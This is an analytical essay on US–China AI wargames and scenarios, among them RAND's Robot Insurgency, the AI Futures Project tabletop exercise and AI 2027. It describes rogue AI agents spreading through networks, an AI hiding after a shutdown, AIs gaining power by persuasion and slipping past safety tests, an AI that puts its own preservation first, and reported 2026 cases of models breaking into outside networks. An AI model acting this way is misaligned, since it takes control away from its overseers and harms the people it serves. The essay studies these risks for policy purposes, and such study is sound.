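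People in Washington have long told stories about a cyber catastrophe, and some specialists distrust them. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a major AI-enabled attack, which Axios had reported they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Scenario writers treat catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic and predict that Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. Journalists then take the worries of serious people as evidence that the threat is serious.

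Lawson criticizes the companies, but some of the criticism also applies to RAND. RAND ran its exercises on network attack in 1995, at the beginning of those thirty years, and most groups became more worried as they played. The crisis always happens in the Day After AGI format, so no group can conclude from playing that it was unlikely. Players in two runs of Robot Insurgency also worried about public panic but could not see how the public would behave. Past false alarms are weaker evidence about the future, however, because AI systems that do much of the hacking themselves could make large attacks cheaper than they were in the 1990s. It is sensible to use a scenario like Cyber Surprise to find out what officials would lack if it happened, but judging how likely it is requires other evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do against well-defended networks.

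### Breakwater

Breakwater, which reportedly dates from April 2026, is the kind of two-sided game that RAND rejected when it created the Day After method. Each player represents a rival AI power. A player who sabotages the other's programme can expect a response, and one who offers restraint may see the offer accepted or exploited. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, an American group can recommend an entente without ever learning whether the other side wanted one.

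Having one person play each side removes disagreement within a government, which was the source of most of what RAND learned from Two Moonshots. In that exercise, players who feared losing the race argued with players who feared the race itself. A single player doesn't have to persuade a sceptical Treasury secretary or wait for the intelligence agencies to agree, so decisions are quicker and more consistent than a real government's, and no cautious colleague can slow down an aggressive player. A larger game could give each power a full committee, but RAND would need far more people for every run.

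Two-player games are easier to compare with theory because the formal models also reduce the contest to two decision-makers. In RAND's equilibrium model, rivals who start from a prisoner's dilemma end up sabotaging each other. If human players in the same position regularly cooperated, researchers would have to ask whether the players valued the outcomes differently from how the model assumes, or whether the game left out a temptation that real leaders would feel. If the players did sabotage each other, researchers could change one rule at a time, for example by letting each side inspect the other's laboratories, to help identify what makes restraint possible.

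## RAND's Robot Insurgency, and whether a rogue AI brings rivals together

In Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, the players know from the start that the trouble comes from China. Robot Insurgency, another of RAND's Day After exercises, opens with an attack that nobody can explain. A week later in the story, the players learn that no government was behind it, and in all four runs they then want Beijing's help. The exercise is therefore relevant to the hope that the United States and China would work together if they saw an AI system escape human control.

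### A cyberattack with no known author

Smith and colleagues set turn 1 in late 2025 or early 2026. A massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and American intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. The government can't establish who is responsible, but the players, acting as the president's advisers, have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. They can consider military options against a state that seems to be involved, or shutting down digital systems, which would itself damage the economy.

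Turn 2 takes place one week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, so their motives are unknown.

The designers deliberately combined the dangers of a cyberattack and a loss of control over AI. A rogue AI would have to act through computer networks, at least at first, so its early moves might look like an ordinary cyberattack. The designers leaned towards the loss-of-control version because the damage could be very large, though they conceded that nobody knows what form it would take.

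RAND ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with four very different groups.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current or former US government principals** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Current or former US government staff** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| **Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere** | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere** | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
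| **Total** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. The officials came from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. Smith and colleagues usually report in how many runs a point came up, but not which ones, so it is hard to tell whether former deputy secretaries reasoned differently from junior analysts. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested options between runs. The most reliable points are those that came up in all four runs, despite these changes and the mix of players.

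### Three suspects and three responses

In every run, the players focused mainly on establishing who had carried out the attack during turn 1. If China had committed this act of war, they wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players might need a broad international coalition and would want China in it. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

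The players saw that they couldn't do all of this at once. A government mobilising forces to block China in the Taiwan Strait will find it very hard to ask China for deep technical cooperation. It can't easily reverse itself a week later either, since Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the request was sincere while its forces were massing nearby. RAND's fixed script leaves that problem out, so the four runs are good evidence of what American players would want from Beijing but don't show how Beijing would respond.

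Some invented numbers illustrate why the players cared about attribution. Suppose that mobilising against China when a rogue AI was responsible does 60 points of harm, because it antagonises a country whose help Washington needs, and that cooperating with China when China was responsible does 40, because it leaves Taiwan exposed. If *p* is the probability that China was responsible, the expected harm is 60 × (1 − *p*) from mobilising and 40 × *p* from cooperating, so mobilising is better only if *p* is above 60%. At 50%, cooperating is better but still has an expected harm of 20 points, which reliable attribution would remove. Two advisers who agree on the probability can still recommend opposite responses if they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

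The players also feared that more attacks were coming. They reported that this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. A real government would probably feel the same pressure, most strongly in the first days, when investigators know least.

The players knew the exercise was about AGI, so they had reason to expect that AI would be involved, yet China was still a prime suspect. Real officials looking at wrecked vehicles in Los Angeles would have no such hint and would probably blame China more readily.

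### Steps that suited any culprit

Since they could not settle who was responsible, the players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had attacked. They settled on these:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including the systems that commanders use to communicate with their forces
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
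- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

It is less clear that the government could carry them out. Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could shut down its connected machines on a large scale, and they wanted a way to target the riskiest ones. This would require knowing which systems are in use and having arrangements with the companies that own them, some of which would be foreign because many robots come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, but two groups that went back to consider prevention raised concerns about security and civil rights. When players needed a list of infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough for them to decide what to unplug.

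The label "no regret" also reflects Washington's point of view. Chinese leaders who saw the United States reinforce its military command systems after a mysterious attack might conclude that it was preparing to strike. The United States could easily send a message explaining the measure if it had a Chinese contact to receive it.

### Asking for help from a country one also wants to deter

Once the players knew about the rogue agents, all four groups wanted to attack them but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which burn out electronic equipment over an area. All four also considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for this threat, set up in advance so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with it. One group pointed out that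 the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making a line to Beijing unreliable during the crisis.

The players still distrusted China, however. They were strongly concerned that China or another state would exploit the emergency, and they wanted flexible ways to deter this while the United States was busy. The cooperation they had in mind was between wary rivals and would probably be limited to dealing with the rogue agents.

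The turn 2 inject removes most of the reasons for refusing, so it is not surprising that all four groups reached this position. It establishes that the agents exist, that no state controls them and that they threaten every country. A real crisis might not make any of these facts so clear. Evidence of misalignment would bring rivals together only if both governments could see it, believed it, did not blame each other for it, and feared the AI more than falling behind. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, and the four were independent, all of them would hold about 24% of the time. They are probably linked, since a government that believes in rogue AI has less reason to blame its rival, so the combined chance would be somewhat higher. Still, the groups' unanimity makes the argument that a rogue AI would unite rivals look stronger than it is.

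### Both governments must see the evidence

In Robot Insurgency, the danger is visible because it strikes everywhere. In practice, early evidence of misalignment is more likely to appear inside one company's laboratory, which a rival government has no right to inspect.

A real case arose in 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes disclosures by the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. In July, as alarm grew over an OpenAI hack, members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. By 9 September, Anthropic had reported its fourth cybersecurity incident. An OpenAI model had also hacked into Australian government servers in June. That news broke only in late September, on the second day of Xi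 Jinping's visit to Washington, according to *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times.

The evidence stayed out of sight for about three months, which would be too long in a crisis like RAND's. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and governments have strategic ones, because a warning that a model has escaped its test environment also gives the rival an idea of how capable the model is. Still, the incidents became public without any agreement between governments, and an AI system that breaks into somebody else's computers creates a victim who may speak up. The visibility condition is most likely to hold for damaging incidents and least likely to hold for early warnings, which come when there would still be time to act calmly.

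### Both governments must believe it

People can see an incident without accepting it as evidence of misalignment. Biddle, who is sceptical, compares the test incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it, and he objects to concluding from them that machines have bad intentions. If he is right, the remedy is better engineering, which a company can do without Beijing's help.

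Biddle describes a model that broke into a server to complete a task its engineers had set. The engineers did not want it to use that method. Some researchers would call this misalignment, and others would call it a badly supervised test. Even a detailed account of what the model did might not settle the disagreement.

People inside the companies were much more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who announced his resignation on 8 September, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, agreed and put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. But neither of them decides whether Washington contacts Beijing. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured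 line and said the technology must develop under human control. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that in arms control, states mostly worried about one another, whereas misalignment adds a danger that does not come from another state. It also notes that opinions vary widely about how far AI will advance.

Specialists in the two countries are closer in their views than their presidents are. Chinese and American experts have discussed loss of control for several years in unofficial talks known as Track II dialogues. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one contributor observes that many of these experts share similar concerns regardless of politics. In a crisis they might persuade their governments that the evidence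 was real, but their influence would depend on whether leaders listened to them or to their generals.

Governments could also do something useful without fully agreeing. A break-in to government servers does harm whether the model was scheming or made a mistake. Alpert worries that an AI system could commit a hostile act with no political decision behind it, and even someone who rejects every prediction of doom can still want to warn the other side that such an act was an accident. Belief in misalignment matters much more for drastic measures, such as halting development, because a government that sees only a testing error would have no reason to accept them.

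### Neither government may blame its rival

This condition looks weakest given turn 1. Until the organisers told them otherwise, the players had to treat Chinese responsibility as a serious possibility. In a real crisis, no organiser would rule it out, and evidence would arrive in pieces from agencies that spend much of their time looking for Chinese hackers.

Existing quarrels would add to the suspicion. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If a stolen American model ran out of control on servers in China, Washington could reasonably blame the theft, and Beijing could reasonably blame the people who built the model.

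A state caught launching a cyberattack could also claim that its AI had acted alone. The victim would then have to choose between cooperating with the attacker and punishing a country that might be innocent. The players seem to have recognized this problem, since they wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to an origin or owner and a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks.

An AI failure can even cast false suspicion on the rival. Biddle recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report falsely indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept it by force. The AI had not escaped control, since a person was supervising it throughout, but its error still brought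 the two countries closer to a clash.

The test incidents of 2026 caused no such confusion, because American companies disclosed what their own models had done. This kind of disclosure creates the best conditions for cooperation, but it requires a developer that knows what happened and is willing to admit it.

### Both must fear the AI more than falling behind

In Two Moonshots, players divided over whether to give up an advantage for the sake of safety. That choice should have been easier in Robot Insurgency, where the AI had already killed people and seized factories. Yet at least some players in every run argued that the country would need AI-enabled defences against such attacks, and wanted plans to develop and deploy them quickly. Smith and colleagues call this a plan for the continuity of research and development. The idea is reasonable, because human defenders might be too slow, but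 to Beijing an American crash programme in defensive AI would look much like a general effort to speed up AI development.

Real leaders argue the same way. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese users rent remotely. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. If each government thinks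 its own lead keeps it safe, frightening incidents could make both speed up.

Specialists disagree about whether the chip dispute will prevent cooperation on safety. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group quoted in Domino Theory, expects talks on technical safety to become harder if Washington publicly describes Chinese progress as the product of illicit extraction and loopholes. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit talks to shared technical dangers such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and exclude chips and access to American models.

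The disagreement is partly about how much cooperation to aim for. A hotline for warning the other side about accidents doesn't set either country back in the race, so governments can set one up without the fourth condition, even if they fear defeat more than AI. A pause is different because the leader gives up some of its lead. Mallaby's bargain offers chips in exchange for restraint, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander ask for so little that no such exchange is needed.

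### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (Malay Mail, 2026). The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but those stalled.

On 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. China's commerce ministry later said that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue as part of that round of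 trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

At the end of Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their announcements, compared in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

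Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. As of mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Lonergan observes that the agreement includes no way to enforce or verify it and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted such measures during the Cold War.

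The presidents appear to have gone a little further when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is vaguer. It says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and it mentions no agreement on military operations. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules that he said could constrain the technology. The results fall far short of the pause in one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop games or the treaty in the written scenario Plan A.

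### Whether the incidents played a part

The incidents cannot explain why the two governments decided to talk, because the leaders agreed to a dialogue in May, before the Australian breach and the outcry that began in July. The May summit was mostly about other things, and AI diplomacy seems to have grown out of a general attempt to steady relations.

The incidents may well have influenced the dialogue. In May the two sides announced talks, and by September they had added a channel specifically for incidents. In between, the public learned that American models could break into outside networks on their own. ChinaTechNews notes that the agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation. News of the Australian breach came too late to have prompted Bessent's proposal of 20 September, although American officials may have known about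 the breach earlier.

The September announcements of the channel mention no particular incident, so they don't settle whether AI incidents prompted it. The governments were also working on military crisis communications at the time, and a line for AI incidents would fit that effort even if no model had ever misbehaved. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy in order to build trust. He was talking about farm trade, but a channel with no defined triggers is easy too. Most likely, the incidents gave the talks a more concrete subject and some urgency, while the wish for calmer relations made the talks possible.

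The year's events fit the four conditions fairly well. The incidents were public, and nobody could blame China for them. Leaders accepted that accidents could happen, though Trump did not accept that AI threatened humanity, and neither government showed any sign of fearing AI more than defeat. The two countries got a warning line but kept competing over chips. This is weak evidence for the argument, because it is one case with no deaths like those in Los Angeles, and a much worse incident might frighten leaders into doing more. It might also leave them unsure whether to treat Beijing as the enemy, as RAND's players were in turn 1.

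RAND's published plans include letting future groups analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. If the players also had a working line to Beijing, with a Chinese team at the other end, the game would be closer to the situation officials have faced since September. It could also show whether the players believed what the Chinese team told them.

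## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

In the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development, people play both China and the AI systems. One participant acts as the AI systems, and the other players can't be sure what goals those systems have. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, RAND wrote the parts of Beijing and the rogue agents before play began.

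The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and called on the leading AI companies to be more open when he left. The project had run the exercise more than 30 times when it wrote its *About Us* page. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. The project also drew on the early games to write AI 2027, its scenario of an AI race.

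### Nine months from superintelligence

The exercise begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can run its own copy. AI is already speeding up AI research and development in both countries.

The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it was the last one in its story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thought governments were unlikely to intervene heavily before AI could automate research engineering, and that no company's security would soon be good enough to keep China out. It expected major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

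The late start lets players spend their four hours on the months that matter most, but it also makes diplomacy harder. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that good endings usually needed trust built over several simulated years. In this exercise, superintelligence is about nine months away at the start, and one government has just stolen the other's most valuable technology. If the two sides fail to agree, it is partly because of these starting conditions.

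### A seat at the table for the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes an afternoon in which he played the AI. A dozen people took part, in roles with influence over AI, including the US president, the president's chief of staff and a representative of the entire AI safety community. The players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training still more powerful systems. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the game, and AI abilities rose at the pace of the team's forecast.

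Adler first rolled dice to determine what his character valued. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity if it had to. Such an AI could be a helpful colleague for much of the game, since its goals conflict with the players' only when somebody threatens to switch it off or replace it. A government that wants to pause AI development may make that threat without realising it.

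In other games too, the AI player draws its goals at random, with set probabilities, from a list that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Suppose a die roll of 1 or 2 produces an AI that shares its developers' goals, a 3 or 4 produces one with some extra goals of its own, and a 5 or 6 produces one that mainly seeks power. On average, two-thirds of the games would then contain an AI that is at least partly misaligned before any player had made a decision. How often the AI took over would depend on this list and its probabilities as well as on the players.

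In most other exercises, nobody plays the AI. Teams in Intelligence Rising own AI systems much as they own armies, and the rogue agents that Smith and colleagues describe exist only in a briefing. Players in those games may misjudge an AI, but it can't deceive them. Someone playing the AI can cooperate for three rounds and then stop, offer the same secret help to both governments, or encourage a quarrel between them.

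The random draw also gives players a reason to consider the AI's advice. If the organisers always made the AI hostile, players who had heard about the game would refuse everything it offered. Because it may be friendly, they could lose by rejecting its advice as well as by trusting it, so they have to judge its goals from its behaviour, as real developers do.

The exercise's obvious weakness is that a person has to play an AI much smarter than any person. Adler writes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The facilitator has to compensate by deciding how much a more capable player would have achieved.

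### A shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an article in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington based on AI 2027, attended by well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the warning was unmistakable. The players responded with an international shutdown, which RAND's players had also wanted, and unplugged all the servers.

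The shutdown took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players thought they had lost. They largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else and expand its power, perhaps by manipulating people or hacking.

The players judged that they had lost without playing out the defeat. A group that doubted the dangers of AI might have judged the same position a win, since a system on a few computers has little computing power and the whole world would have been hunting for it. But the hidden AI could wait, and the players could not confirm that they had found every copy.

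According to the article, another problem with the shutdown was that the players also switched off any AI systems that might have competed with the rogue one. The article discusses researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that well-aligned AI systems could compete for power as effectively as rogue ones, so the outcome would depend mainly on which side had more resources. Someone who accepts this would want to keep the trustworthy systems running. The article warns that this could commit humanity to building ever more powerful AI in case a rogue one is hiding somewhere, and favors developing AI slowly, with restraint at every step.

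The shutdown in the game was international, which gives some support to the hope that a rogue AI would bring rivals together. The game also suggests that cooperation may be too slow if it begins only after the escape. Governments could shorten the months this takes by agreeing in advance which data centres to close first and how to check that the other side had closed its own.

### A pause proposed by Washington, and one proposed by Beijing

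Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two games in which one government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. His account leaves out the other players' names and his own role because he played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants describe a meeting but not reveal who was there.

In the game that resembled Plan A, a written scenario of a US–China deal, the worried government was American. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance of AI. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

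Kwa's explanation is that China has much less leverage than the United States, which has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, the United States can race and will probably win if it accepts some risk of an AI takeover. China's alternative is losing the race, so it would agree to almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the first game, where Washington proposed the deal, China could not even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

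In an invented example, each government values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at 10, sharing the future under a deal at 60 and an AI takeover at zero. The United States has a 90% chance of winning the race if the AIs do not take over.

| If both governments put the chance of a takeover at | Racing is worth to the US | Racing is worth to China | A deal is worth to each |
|---|---|---|---|
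| **10%** | 82 | 17 | 60 |
| **50%** | 46 | 10 | 60 |

China prefers the deal in both rows, even when it is hardly worried about AI. The United States prefers the deal only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above about 34%. In this example, a pause depends on what the leading country believes, and the beliefs of the country in second place make almost no difference.

The Optimal China game went much the same way. Even if China led on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, it could still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about takeover.

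Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively, although he agrees that its position was rough. He would like to rerun the scenario with China pushing harder for a deal early on. China would have to make racing less attractive to Washington. In the invented numbers, if the Americans believed their chance of winning was only 50%, racing would be worth about 50 points to them even with a 10% chance of takeover, and they would prefer the deal. Faster Chinese progress or a believable threat of sabotage might convince them, but a threat could also start the war that both sides wanted to avoid. Kwa adds that the late start left China little time to act.

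The two games are weak evidence for a general rule about leverage. Each was played only once, and different players might have found a better Chinese strategy. The AI's goals are also drawn at random, so the humans may have faced an easier opponent in the first game. The draw matters less if, as Kwa says, the pause saved them, because an AI has fewer chances to act on bad goals while its development is on hold. A better test would repeat both versions several times with the same AI goals and add a version in which both governments were worried.

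The first game started with an American government that already wanted a pause. It shows that such a government might get one, but gives no reason to expect such a government to exist. The players thought the real government would be less worried and less competent than the one in the game.

### How the AIs won

The AI in Optimal China sought power but would not break certain ethical rules to get it. The American companies' safety tests did not detect the power-seeking because they mainly covered outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Kwa doubts that good tests for power-seeking or persuasion exist in reality either, since realistic environments for them are hard to build.

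Kwa concluded from his games that AIs can take over through persuasion quite early, when they are very good at it but not yet superhuman. Beyond a certain point, anyone who wants to keep up with rivals needs AI advisers, so a minister who suspects that an AI adviser is biased can't easily dismiss it if the other country's ministers are keeping theirs. In the games, the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals, and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing creates many such conflicts.

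Persuasion can make even an obedient AI dangerous. The players assumed that one of the AIs' goals was to follow a specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave, and used OpenAI's as a reference. AIs that persuade the specification's writers to change it can follow it exactly and still pursue their own values. Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games, but he thinks that, as a precaution, developers should perhaps make AIs more willing to accept correction and less likely to exert undue influence on users.

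Under the specification, the AIs put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model's operator gives it. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. The AIs did not act as one character, and copies with different prompts often came into conflict.

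A reader of Kwa's account objected that real AIs would probably have thousands or millions of separate goals, so a game with only a few kinds of AI leaves out most of them. The reply was that computing power in the game was very unevenly spread. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which shared essentially the same prompt, made up 20% of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups controlled around 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The public had its own advanced AIs during part of the game, but these did not change the outcome.

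At one stage, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because its factories produced the replacements. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 4 a month, a month's output is 4% of the total. If strikes reduce the total to 20 units, the same output is 20%, and whoever controls the factories can overtake everyone else within months. Attacks on data centres might therefore slow AI development while giving both countries a stronger reason to fight over the island. Even without strikes, a sudden change in technology could have a similar effect, for example if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

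A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried about another result of losing Taiwan. If the United States lost its chip supply and China ended up with about as much computing power, neither country's leading developer would have much of a lead. A developer that found signs of misalignment then couldn't slow down to fix the problem without being overtaken.

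### No published tally

The AI Futures Project describes the results of its games only in general terms and has not published a count of how they ended. Most games end with superintelligence being developed. Sometimes the governments fail to pay attention and power passes to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks always happen, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and in a few games the conflict grows into a world war.

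If "a few" means three to five of the 30 games, 10% to 17% led to world war. Those figures don't estimate the real chance of war, because every game started with a theft and a race already under way. Superintelligence also arrived often partly because of the game's design, since the forecast behind it has AI improving quickly unless somebody stops it. The mix of endings is more informative, because players starting from the same position reached anything from a company takeover to a world war.

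To learn much more, outsiders would need a record of each game's players, AI goals, main moves and ending, as well as the rules, which readers on LessWrong have asked the project to publish. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a person who had played one of the project's games for more than six hours wished for a simulation that responded accurately to players' creative strategies. In practice, the game master had to make decisions quickly. The player felt they had learned about as much from a different game that lasted an hour and a half.

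Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* is the closest thing to an outside trial of the exercise. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged and then adapted it for animal advocates. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 for a three-hour version with four rounds, set in January 2029. They played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners, funders and the media. The group has published the materials, including the starting scenario and the probability cards given to each player.

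The American team tightened chip export controls. China expanded its own chip production and signed a deal with the European Union for components. The two powers agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and China began stockpiling food for a war. By the last turn, world war looked close. Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended with escalation between the United States and China.

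The group's list of roles does not include an AI player, so the escalation may have come from people alone. In the Warsaw game, vegan employees at an AI company also went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until American companies reached AGI, when the employees became replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. If that is realistic, employees who want their company to slow down have to act before AGI arrives.

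These few runs are not an independent check on the AI Futures Project's results, because the project advised on the design and the adaptation kept the basic form of the original exercise. Sentient Futures also calls its starting scenario amateur forecasting and says the game is not meant as a prediction. Still, most of the Warsaw players came from outside AI policy and had been asked to think about chickens, and their game came close to a world war.

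## AI 2027: a written scenario of a race

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a story that runs from mid-2025 to 2030. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, as they race to build superintelligence. The story splits in October 2027. In one ending a misaligned AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the United States comes to dominate a rich and peaceful world. Players in the project's exercise take over the story in April 2027.

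### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety research and policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in computing power. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland says he wrote his first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication.

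The team wrote the first few months of the story, then worked out what would follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and did it again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those trends are less useful for 2027, when AI in the story starts to speed up AI research. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop games and comments from more than 100 people.

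*AI 2027* was meant to be an accurate prediction, its authors say, but they didn't expect every event in it to happen. Lifland told AXRP that on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

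The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because they feared that a single ending would make them seem too sure of disaster.

### Whether 2027 was the right year

When the project began, Kokotajlo's median date for the sudden acceleration of AI was 2027, meaning he thought it was as likely to come before then as after. By publication his median was 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

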